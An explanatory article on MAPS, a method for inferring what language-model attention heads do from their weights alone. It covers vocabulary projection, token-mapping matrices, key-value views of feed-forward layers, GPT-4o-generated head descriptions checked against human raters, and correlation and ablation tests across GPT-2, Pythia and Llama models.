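# Amit Elhelo's MAPS and weight-based interpretability of language models

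## How an attention head's weights can be turned into a table of tokens

MAPS, short for Mapping Attention head ParameterS, is a method for working out what a language model's attention heads do from the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva introduced it at Tel Aviv University in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which they published at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Analysts can use MAPS to find which heads perform an operation chosen in advance, such as going from a country to its capital, and how strongly. They can also use it to find what a given head mainly does. Both uses are input-free, meaning that the analyst draws conclusions from the weights alone, without feeding the model any text. This is possible because of some fairly simple algebra about how these models are built.

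### Tokens, vectors and the logit lens

A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Of the models Elhelo and Geva studied, GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2 have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and Llama-3.1 has about 130,000. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers (1,600 in GPT-2 XL), which is stored as a row of the embedding matrix E. At the output, the model uses the unembedding matrix U, which has one column per token. Multiplying a vector by U gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

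A stack of layers sits between E and U. At every text position, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so at any depth this vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which copies transformed information from some text positions to others. A feed-forward layer applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately.

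Because all the layers write into the same running vector, one can try to read it before the final layer. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist took vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and multiplied them by the unembedding matrix, as though the model had finished. The resulting tokens often looked like sensible early guesses at the next word. The technique became known as the logit lens, after the term for a token's raw score. It is an early example of vocabulary projection, which means multiplying an internal vector or weight matrix by E or U to read it as tokens.

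*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that a model may represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next. Another drawback here is that the lens needs an input. The mid-layer vectors it reads exist only once the model has been run on a sentence, and its results hold for that sentence.

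### From a head to a table

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic moved from decoding vectors to analyzing weights. They argued that the residual stream is the wrong thing to decode because it is only a sum of contributions from many components. They proposed multiplying out each component's weights instead to see how the component connects to the output.

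The simplest case is a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. The product of its embedding matrix E and unembedding matrix U is a table with a row and a column for every token. This table describes the model completely and can be computed without any input text. Because the model can predict the next token only from the current one, at best it approximates how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

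Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head performs two separable operations. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines which positions the head attends to. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at the positions it can attend to and produces attention weights, non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The value-output matrix, W_VO (Anthropic calls it OV), determines what the head writes when it attends to a position.

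To see where W_VO comes from, let x_j be the row vector at position j and A_ij the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The head multiplies each x_j by a value matrix W_V, which compresses it to a short vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It averages these short vectors using the attention weights. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, which restores the full width, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

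output_i = (Σ_j A_ij x_j W_V) W_O = Σ_j A_ij x_j (W_V W_O) = Σ_j A_ij x_j W_VO

W_V and W_O can be merged because there is no non-linear step between them and because an attention weight is a single number, which can be applied before or after a matrix with the same result. Some newer designs add a non-linear step. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted a gate between W_V and W_O, a set of multipliers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from its input, and found that it consistently improved performance. If the gate is one number per head, it can be applied after both matrices, just like an attention weight, and W_VO stays the same up to a scaling. In the best-performing version, each component of the short vector has its own multiplier, so no single W_VO exists for all inputs. The models that Elhelo and Geva examined use the older design,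 without a gate.

Now suppose that the head attends entirely to a position holding token s, and that the vector there is still the token's embedding, e_s. The head writes e_s W_VO. Multiplying by U shows how much this raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. Doing the same for all tokens at once means replacing e_s with the whole matrix E:

M = E W_VO U

This is the token-mapping matrix that MAPS is based on. E has one row per token and d columns, W_VO is d by d, and U has d rows and one column per token, so M has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row s and column t measures how strongly the head promotes t when the input is s. Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns, so they write the factors in the opposite order, W_U W_OV W_E, which gives the same table with rows and columns swapped. Earlier work on vocabulary projections includes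 a version with E on both sides, which equals M when the model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, meaning that both use the same numbers.

Suppose a model uses vectors of two numbers. The embedding of "France" is (1,0), the embedding of "Paris" is (0,1), and each token's unembedding equals its embedding. The head's W_VO matrix has the rows (0,1) and (0,0). When the head reads "France", it multiplies (1,0) by W_VO and writes the first row, (0,1). Each token's score is the dot product of this output with the token's unembedding, so "Paris" scores 1 and "France" scores 0. When the head reads "Paris", it writes the second row, (0,0), so both tokens score 0.

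| Token the head reads | Score for "France" | Score for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 1 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 |

So this head maps a country to its capital, but not the reverse. If the first row of W_VO were (0,−1), the head would lower the score of "Paris" whenever it attended to "France". MAPS also looks for this kind of suppression.

A full-sized M can be read the same way. A head that copies whatever it attends to has large numbers on the diagonal, where the token read and the token promoted are the same. Elhage and colleagues found that copying was very common in the small models they studied. In one model with a single attention layer, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be copying heads, judging by a summary statistic (mostly positive eigenvalues). They regard this statistic as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

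They also found that the separation of the two jobs affects the model's behaviour. The token a head attends to determines what the head promotes, and the token at the current position affects only how much the head attends to it. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They treat these errors as small bugs in the model that are visible in its weights.

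With 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries for one head, so the tables for GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads would hold about 3 trillion numbers in total. Most of these numbers are redundant, because everything passes through the short vector in the middle of the head. If that vector has 64 components, every row of M is a combination of at most 64 underlying patterns. Software can store M's factors separately and compute only the rows it needs, but the full table is still too large for anyone to read. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database without being able to hold it in one's head. Elhelo and Geva mainly contribute a way to query M. They check whether known pairs for a chosen operation, such as France and Paris, rank highly in M. To examine a particular head, they inspect the rows of the tokens whose embeddings W_VO stretches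 the most.

### What the algebra licenses

In a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, M describes nearly everything a head does to the output. If we ignore normalisation and bias terms and hold the attention weights fixed, the final scores are exactly the sum of the no-layer table E U and each head's M, weighted by attention. Elhage and colleagues used only attention-only models with at most two layers in their worked examples, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers, with feed-forward layers in between. In a deep model, M describes only the direct path from a token's embedding through one head to the output.

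When a head in layer 20 reads a position, the vector there is the sum of the embedding and the output of every earlier layer. W_VO acts on the whole sum, so the token's row of M is one term in the result, and not necessarily the largest. Some of the other terms come from earlier heads, whose W_VO matrices multiply with this one to form what Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, 25 to a layer, which form 705,000 pairs in which one head can feed another. Further terms come from the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters and cannot be multiplied through in the same way because they are not linear.

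A recent case from Anthropic shows that a token's vector can hold information the token itself doesn't convey. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unremarkable "a" earlier in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had written Zambia-related information at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The example concerns where a head attends, which W_QK determines, but W_VO reads the same altered vectors. Luger and colleagues keep the 2021 division between the two matrices but describe what each one reads and writes in terms of features instead of tokens. Features are directions in the model's internal space that a second network has learned from data.

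To partly account for earlier layers, Elhelo and Geva pass each embedding through the model's first feed-forward layer before multiplying by W_VO, except for heads in the first layer. The analysis still needs no input text, because a feed-forward layer handles each position separately and can process the vocabulary one token at a time. Elhelo and Geva used this step for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, where skipping it gave better results. So the best starting point for the table varies by model, and theory does not predict which one to use.

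M also leaves out the layers after the head. It applies U directly to the head's output, but in the model every later layer can read, transform or cancel that output. Some heads matter only through their effect on later layers. For example, suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. An induction head, a type that Elhage and colleagues identified, attends back to "Curie" and copies it. It can find "Curie" only because a head in an earlier layer has recorded there which token came before. The earlier head matters because it influences where the induction head attends, and this influence would not be visible in the earlier head's M.

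The table also leaves out normalisation, which rescales the model's running vector before each layer and again before U. The common version subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. An analyst can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices, because the divisor depends on the whole vector and therefore on the input. A fixed positive divisor would not change the order of the tokens within a row of M, but the division makes raw scores hard to compare between heads in different layers. MAPS's relation score avoids this problem by using only the ranking within each row.

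Treating the divisor as fixed introduces an error, however, because the head's own output helps to determine the divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. They estimated each head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the divisor held fixed, then compared this with the true direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output and normalising again. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the size of the true effect. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had retrained to work without the division. The 49% figure does not carry over directly to MAPS, because the test used vectors from a running model and not M itself, but M relies on the same simplification.

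M also leaves out bias terms, the constants that many models add after a multiplication. Because attention weights sum to 1, a bias on the value step adds the same vector to the head's output whatever the head attends to. In the table, it would add the same set of numbers to every row. This would not change the difference between the rows for France and Egypt, but it could change which tokens score highest in both.

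M does not include W_QK, so it contains no information about when the head attends to a token. A large entry for France and Paris means only that the head would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France". Elhelo and Geva list this among the method's limitations, along with the missing biases and the restriction to operations that pairs of single tokens can express. The algebra guarantees that the direct path exists and that M measures it, up to normalisation and biases. How much of a head's effect goes through that path must be tested empirically and may differ from head to head.

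## What people and models see when they read the projected weights

The quickest check on a projected weight is to look at the tokens that score highest. These tokens should be random if the projection is unrelated to what the weight does, so if they share a theme, such as drinks or past-tense verbs, the projection probably reflects something the model learned. Mor Geva and several co-authors checked feed-forward layers this way years before Geva and Elhelo turned to attention heads.

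### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described a feed-forward layer as a list of paired vectors, which they called keys and values. The layer compares the vector x at a text position with each key k_i and passes the result through a non-linear function f to get a coefficient m_i. It then adds up the value vectors v_i in proportion to their coefficients. Leaving out bias terms:

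FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i = Σ_i m_i v_i

So a key determines when its pair becomes active, and the value determines what the layer then writes.

They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, which has 4,096 pairs in each layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. To find what activated a key, they ran the model on every opening of every sentence in its training data ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 openings with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface features, such as a text ending in "substitutes". Keys in higher layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

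The researchers read the values without using any text, by multiplying each value vector by the unembedding matrix U and ranking the tokens. The coefficient that scales each value depends on the input, but in this model it is never negative, so it cannot reverse the ranking. They then compared each value's top token with the next word in the text that activated its key most strongly. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, whereas a random guess from the model's vocabulary would be right 0.0004% of the time. The values in the upper layers clearly hold information about the next word, but a value's top token is still usually wrong as a prediction.

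Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for themes instead of exact predictions. They sampled 160 value vectors from the same Wikipedia model and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. Graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and marked any pattern that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 vector, for instance, promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". They also added a control, a set of random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

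| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | Real value vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia model | 55.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |

People evidently see patterns in noise, about two fifths as often as they see them in real weights. The gap is wider for patterns of meaning, which covered 24.9% of the tokens for GPT-2's real vectors and 4% for its random ones. The students probably missed some patterns too, because many tokens are rare words or fragments and the students saw them without context. Each vector took them 8.5 minutes on average, so reading all 36,864 value vectors in this small version of GPT-2 would take more than 5,000 hours.

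The readings also passed a practical test. The researchers spent under five minutes picking ten GPT-2 value vectors whose top tokens included words like "safe" and "thank", then fixed their coefficients at a high value while the model generated text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Ten vectors selected by an automatic toxicity grader lowered the share only to 52.7%. The test required running the model, but the researchers chose their vectors by reading the weights.

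A feed-forward layer's combined output can be harder to interpret than its individual value vectors. When the students read the combined output of a GPT-2 layer on real text, only 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, excluding common function words and punctuation, compared with 36.7% for single value vectors. In the Wikipedia model, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that a layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values in at least 68% of cases. Researchers still use the key-value description. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), as its title indicates, compares it with networks trained specifically to extract features.

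### Carrying every weight into token space

The projection is easier to interpret for value vectors, because the layer adds them directly to the residual stream, which U eventually decodes. Keys and query-key matrices are used only to compare vectors and add nothing to the stream, so it is less obvious what multiplying them by U would mean. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to project these weights too.

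They worked mainly with GPT-2, where U is simply the embedding matrix E with its rows and columns swapped. Since U has far more columns than rows, there are matrices U′ for which U U′ = I, the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Such a U′ is a right-inverse of U. One can insert U U′ into any product inside the model without altering the result. For a feed-forward key k:

x · k = x (U U′) kᵀ = (x U)(U′ kᵀ)

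The first bracket contains the token scores that the logit lens would give for x, so the second must also contain one number per token. Its largest numbers suggest which tokens the key responds to. Doing the same with the other weights gives the middle column of this table.

| Weights | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | v U | v U |
| Feed-forward key k | U′ kᵀ | E kᵀ |
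| Value-output matrix W_VO | U′ W_VO U | E W_VO U |
| Query-key matrix W_QK | U′ W_QK U′ᵀ | E W_QK Eᵀ |

The right-hand column replaces U′ with E, which is not an exact right-inverse. Dar and colleagues made this substitution because people read only the top of each list, and the standard exact choice, the pseudo-inverse, spreads information over the whole vocabulary. They tested both on pairs of random vectors by keeping only the 1,000 largest entries of each list and comparing the products of the shortened lists with the original products. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the pseudo-inverse scored 0.10 and E scored 0.83. The readable lists therefore rest on an approximation, but they still have a plain meaning. E kᵀ lists how strongly the key responds to each token's embedding, and E W_VO U is the token-mapping matrix M.

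Dar and colleagues then read the 50 largest entries of this matrix for some of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium. One head in layer 21 paired fragments with surnames, such as "Hug" with "Hughes". Another, in layer 19, paired a word's first letter with its last token, such as "C" with "arette" for "cigarette". A third, in layer 20, linked prepositions to nouns that often follow them, such as "on" to "behalf". They chose these heads by hand, so the examples show that readable heads exist but not how common they are. Their examples of matching feed-forward keys and values are also selective, drawn at random from only the roughly 5% of pairs whose top 100 tokens overlapped by at least 15%.

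Their comparison of separately trained models is more persuasive because it does not rely on people spotting patterns. They took versions of BERT, an older language model, that had started training from different random numbers. They projected the weights of two versions into token space, measured how strongly the projected vectors correlated, and used an algorithm to match each layer of one model to a layer of the other. Layers tended to match the layer with the same number, whereas the matches looked random without the projection. This is good evidence that token space gives different models a common set of coordinates, but weaker evidence that the top few tokens describe what a component does, since the correlations used the whole vocabulary.

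Dar and colleagues also studied how further training changes a model's weights. They trained the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and projected the difference. The top tokens were often words for judging films, such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". These words appeared in the changes to the query, key and value matrices of the attention heads and to the feed-forward keys, but not in the changes to the feed-forward values or the attention output matrices, which write to the residual stream. A plausible reason is that the retrained model ends in a classifier that outputs a label, so its last layers no longer have to write anything that U can decode. If so, this method could miss changes in what a model writes whenever the new task does not require producing words.

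Another way to read a matrix is to break it into its strongest directions with a singular value decomposition. This rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple operations that each detect one direction in the input and write one direction to the output. As Elhelo and Geva note, Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected such directions into tokens in 2022 and used a language model to interpret them, an approach that *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* has since developed for feed-forward weights. Elhelo and Geva object that this approach leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. A researcher who sees that a direction promotes the names of capitals still can't tell whether the head produces them from countries, languages or other capitals.

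### How MAPS chooses what to read

MAPS keeps the pairs, but researchers still have to choose which of the 2.5 billion entries in a head's table to look at. Dar and colleagues took the largest. Elhelo and Geva see two problems with that. One is that the length of a token's embedding affects its scores. If two embeddings point in the same direction and one is three times as long, their rows of M rank the tokens identically, but every entry in the longer one's row is three times as large, so that row can fill the top of the list. The other is that the largest entries may come from only a few rows, or even one, and so describe the head's effect on only a few tokens.

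Elhelo and Geva therefore choose rows first. They give each token t a saliency score, which measures how much W_VO stretches its embedding e_t:

σ_t = ‖e_t W_VO‖ / ‖e_t‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing by the embedding's length removes the advantage of long embeddings, and taking the top entries from each of many rows prevents one row from dominating. The division corrects only for the token the head reads, so a token with a long unembedding vector can still score highly in many rows. Elhelo and Geva correct for this in a separate analysis of how many different tokens each head promotes.

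The two rules select almost entirely different entries from the same head. In GPT-2 XL, the average Jaccard similarity between the largest entries and the salient ones was 0.01. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined, so two sets of 100 pairs would have only about two in common. The low overlap does not show which rule describes the head better. The case for saliency rests on the two objections, which are sensible, but a head may rarely or never attend to a token with high saliency.

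For each head, the MAPS pipeline takes the 30 most salient tokens and lists the five tokens that M ranks highest for each. It gives these lists to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asks it to describe the inputs and the most obvious pattern, or to answer "Unclear". Elhelo and Geva ran the pipeline on all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

One of the clearest results is head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B. These are some of its mappings, with repeated spellings removed:

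| Token the head reads | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|
| week | month, months, season |
| weeks | months, month, summer, season, year |
| month | year, yearly |
| years | decade, decades, aging, century, life |
| overnight | month, week, weeks, acci, months |

GPT-4o described this as linking periods of time to related ones, often longer ones. That description fits most of the rows. Inspection can reveal relations like this one, which an analyst working from a prepared list might not have thought to test. The table is clear but still contains noise, such as the fragment "acci". Other heads are better described by a topic than by an operation. For example, head 2 in layer 26 of GPT-2 XL maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber", "lightsaber" to "Jedi", and "Klingon" to "starship".

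GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The rate was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Elhelo and Geva examined 107 of the heads with patterns and classed 38% as semantic, 36% as algorithmic (such as capitalising a word) and 26% as linguistic (such as completing "inhib" to "inhibition").

These descriptions cover only the thirty tokens in each table on which the head acts most strongly, about 0.06% of the vocabulary. How representative those tokens are probably varies with depth, since Elhelo and Geva found that saliency was most skewed towards particular tokens in some of the early layers and then levelled off. Where the scores are more even, a cutoff of thirty is harder to justify.

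### Checking GPT-4o against people

Five graduate students checked the descriptions for a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they judged that GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of its errors, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see, so about 17% of the sampled heads got a spurious description.

The risk is higher for someone deciding whether to believe a particular description. GPT-4o described only about 62% of heads, so the spurious descriptions make up roughly a quarter of those it gave. Removing them and adding the few patterns it missed leaves about half of all heads with a pattern that a person can see. GPT-4o described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the students saw one, and they rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

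The students counted a pattern only if it was apparent in at least 20 of the 30 mappings. GPT-4o's instructions did not include this threshold, so some of its "spurious" patterns may be real but weaker. On the other hand, the students had GPT-4o's description in front of them while they judged, which could have led them to see patterns they would otherwise have missed, so a blind comparison would have been a harder test.

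A control like the random vectors of 2022 would also help. Elhelo and Geva tested randomly generated heads against their predefined relations, but they don't report doing so with the GPT-4o pipeline. People could fit 16% of the tokens from random vectors into patterns, so a language model that tends to over-report might also find patterns in random heads. The 62% is hard to interpret without knowing how often that happens. Language models are still attractive for this work because they save people hours of reading. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a similar automated pipeline to study individual weights in models where most weights are zero.

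### Why early layers read poorly

Projection worked poorly on early layers in the 2020 feed-forward study and again in MAPS, although the 2022 study found themes in value vectors at every depth. In 2020, Geva and colleagues suspected the problem was that their projection "naïvely" assumed every layer uses the same embedding space. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Nora Belrose and colleagues tested this idea on the vectors that models compute as they run.

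They found that the change in representation between layers, which they call representational drift, builds up gradually with depth, so multiplying an early vector by U is like reading one language with a related language's dictionary. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. Its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the averages for a small and a large Pythia model differed from each other by 0.0068 bits.

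The tuned lens corrects for drift by giving each layer ℓ its own translator, a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ. It converts a mid-layer vector h to A_ℓ h + b_ℓ, then applies the model's final normalisation and U. Belrose and colleagues trained the translators to reproduce the model's final predictions. The translated vectors gave much better predictions than the logit lens, including in early layers of GPT-Neo where the logit lens had produced nothing sensible. So the original vectors already contained at least some of the information, in a form that U could not decode.

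For M, drift means that an early head may write in a form far from what U expects, even though E suits the vectors it reads. For a late head, the mismatch is between E and the vectors it reads. Another explanation for early layers, from Elhelo and Geva, is that their heads may compute general-purpose features for later layers to use. No translation would turn such a feature into a meaningful list of next words. The tuned lens cannot fully separate this explanation from drift, because a translator trained to match the final output can also learn to imitate some of what the later layers do.

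Neither explanation accounts for the drop in the last layers, where U should fit best. In a 2022 study of feed-forward layers, Geva and colleagues found that some value vectors in the upper layers promote rare, unlikely tokens, apparently to leave an already settled prediction unchanged. Some late attention heads may do something similar, which could explain the drop, but the MAPS study did not test for this.

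Adding translators to MAPS might make the early heads easier to read, and Elhelo and Geva suggest similar linear mappings as future work. But MAPS would lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't require running the model. Belrose and colleagues trained their translators for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, so the model had to process about 65 million tokens.

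## Whether the weights predict what the heads do when the model runs

A head's table of tokens can show a clear pattern even if the head rarely behaves that way on real text. Before MAPS, researchers mostly compared weights with behavior one head at a time. They found an interesting head by experimenting on a running model, then looked at its weights to confirm what it did.

### Checking single heads

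Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small predicts which of two names completes a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and the sentence stops at "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". By swapping in head outputs from sentences with other names, they found three heads, which they called name movers, that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, they took the vector at each name after the first feed-forward layer, multiplied it by the head's W_VO and by U, and counted how often the same name was among the top five tokens. The rate was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that lower the score of the names they attend to. These passed the same test 98% of the time when the researchers reversed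 the sign of W_VO. The test still required input text because the name vectors came from a running model.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of the two suppressing heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, making "war" more likely. The weights predict that, for 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token will put it among the ten the head suppresses most. On real text, this happened in 78.2% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, so the table is a good guide to this head's behaviour.

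In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) scored every head in many models, with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, on moving to the next item in a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday". A head succeeded on a token if the next item outscored every other item in its sequence. They called it a successor head if it succeeded on more than half of the tokens.

### Scoring every head on a list of relations

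Elhelo and Geva extended this kind of search to many operations. They represent a relation R as a list D_R of token pairs (s, t), such as France and Paris. A head's relation score is the share of pairs for which M ranks the target t among the k highest tokens in the row of the source s:

φ_R(M) = (1/|D_R|) Σ_{(s,t)∈D_R} 1[t ∈ topk(m_s)]

Here |D_R| is the number of pairs and m_s is the row of M for s. The last term equals 1 if t is in the top k and 0 otherwise. The suppression variant replaces m_s with −m_s, so a head scores highly if it ranks capitals at the bottom when the input is a country.

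In MAPS, a head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. GPT-2's country-to-capital list has 43 pairs and k is 10, so a head qualifies if 7 capitals rank in the top ten for their countries, even if the other 36 don't. The best head in GPT-2 XL scores 0.98, or 42 of the 43, so the same label covers heads of very different strength. Each success is harder than in Gould and colleagues' test, because the target must outrank almost the whole vocabulary, but a head needs far fewer successes.

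| Group | Relations |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic | copying a word, copying a name, word to first letter, word to last letter, year to following year |
| Knowledge | country to capital, country to language, object to broader class, product to company, worker to workplace |
| Linguistic | adjective to comparative, adjective to superlative, noun to pronoun, verb to past tense, word to antonym, compound, homophone or synonym |
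| Translation | English to French, English to Spanish |

The six models were GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. Both words in a pair must be single tokens, so the lists depend on the model's vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva dropped any list left with 30 pairs or fewer, which left 15 relations for Pythia, 18 for GPT-2 XL and Phi-2, and 19 for Llama-3.1. They set k to 1 for the two copying relations and 10 for the rest. For Llama-3.1 they raised these values to 3 and 25 respectively, because its larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same concept, such as "Wasser" alongside "water".

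For most models, MAPS passes embeddings through the first feed-forward layer, a step that comes from Wang, Gould and their colleagues. A finding by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) suggests why this helps. In GPT-2 medium, the heads that produce capital cities rely mainly on what early feed-forward layers, especially the first, have written at the country's position. Layers 9 to 14 also contribute, but MAPS leaves them out.

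If a head ranked tokens at random, a given capital would reach the top ten of 50,000 about once in 5,000 tries. But a head with no learned function might still score well if related words have similar embeddings. To test for this, Elhelo and Geva replaced each W_VO with a matrix of random numbers that had the average mean and spread of the real matrices in its layer. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed the threshold for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. None passed in the other five models. The threshold therefore separates trained heads from random ones well, but multiplying two narrow random matrices would have given a closer control, because a real W_VO is the product of two narrow matrices.

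### Comparing the scores with what heads write

Elhelo and Geva ran five of the models, all except Phi-2, on four short templates, such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the source word, multiplied it by U, and checked whether the target was in the top k. This gave each head a score based on its behaviour, which they compared with the score from its weights. They did this once with the head forced to attend only to the source word and once with its attention free.

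| Model and relation | Correlation, attention restricted | Correlation, attention free | Highest score from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, worker to workplace | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Pythia 12B, name copying | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
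| GPT-2 XL, country to capital | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The restricted test addresses one of the main doubts about M, which is that M uses a token's embedding, whereas the head reads a vector that earlier layers have altered. Most correlations in this test are above 0.7, so for these relations the alterations usually don't change which heads score highly. Some of the weak results involve relations that no head performs well. In Llama-3.1 8B, for example, no head maps more than about a tenth of workers to their workplaces. Low scores don't explain the weak result for name copying in Pythia 12B, where the best head scores 0.65. There the weights predict what heads write when they attend to a name, but predict it much less well when the heads can attend elsewhere.

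For most relations, only a small share of heads score above zero, so a few heads largely determine the correlation coefficient. In Llama-3.1 70B, for example, 118 of the 5,120 heads score above zero for capitals. Both scores also use U to read the head's output, so we can't tell from their agreement whether later layers use that output in a way that matches this reading.

How strongly head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small copies names depends on the prompt. Its name-copying score from the weights is 0.88, but its behavioural score is only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name. The behavioural score rises to 0.92 when the prompt gives two examples of copying, "John" to "John" and "Donna" to "Donna", before the name. The weights correctly show that the head can copy names, but not that it mostly doesn't do so in the plainer sentence. Testing the head only on that sentence might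 miss the ability altogether.

Elhelo and Geva also tested source words that the model splits into several tokens, which have no row of their own in M. They used up to 11 relations in GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models, and asked whether scores based on single-token words still predicted the heads' outputs. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was either higher than for single-token words or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it fell by at most 0.13 and stayed at 0.63 or above. This is good evidence that the scores carry over to longer words, but scores that predict poorly for single-token words also predict poorly for longer ones. For name copying in Pythia 12B with attention unrestricted, for example, the correlation on this one template was 0.38 for single-token names and 0.33 for longer ones.

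### Removing the heads

Ablation tests whether the model depends on the heads that score highly. Elhelo and Geva wrote prompts for 13 relations, such as "The capital of France is", and set the outputs of each relation's highest-scoring heads to zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen other heads, repeating this five times. They also measured how removing a relation's heads affected up to five other tasks.

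| Model and relation | Heads removed | Heads at or above 15% | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL, country to capital | 38 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country to capital | 19 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 26 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
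| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 28 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

The results for capitals are strong. In Pythia 12B, removing the 75 heads left accuracy on two other tasks almost unchanged, going from 0.89 to 0.90, so the damage was specific to the relation. Removing the comparative heads did more general damage, cutting accuracy on other tasks from 0.92 to 0.63. Some relations, including four in Pythia 6.9B, had no suitable comparison task. The random heads are a weaker control because Elhelo and Geva did not match them by layer, and the heads they classified were mostly in the middle and upper layers.

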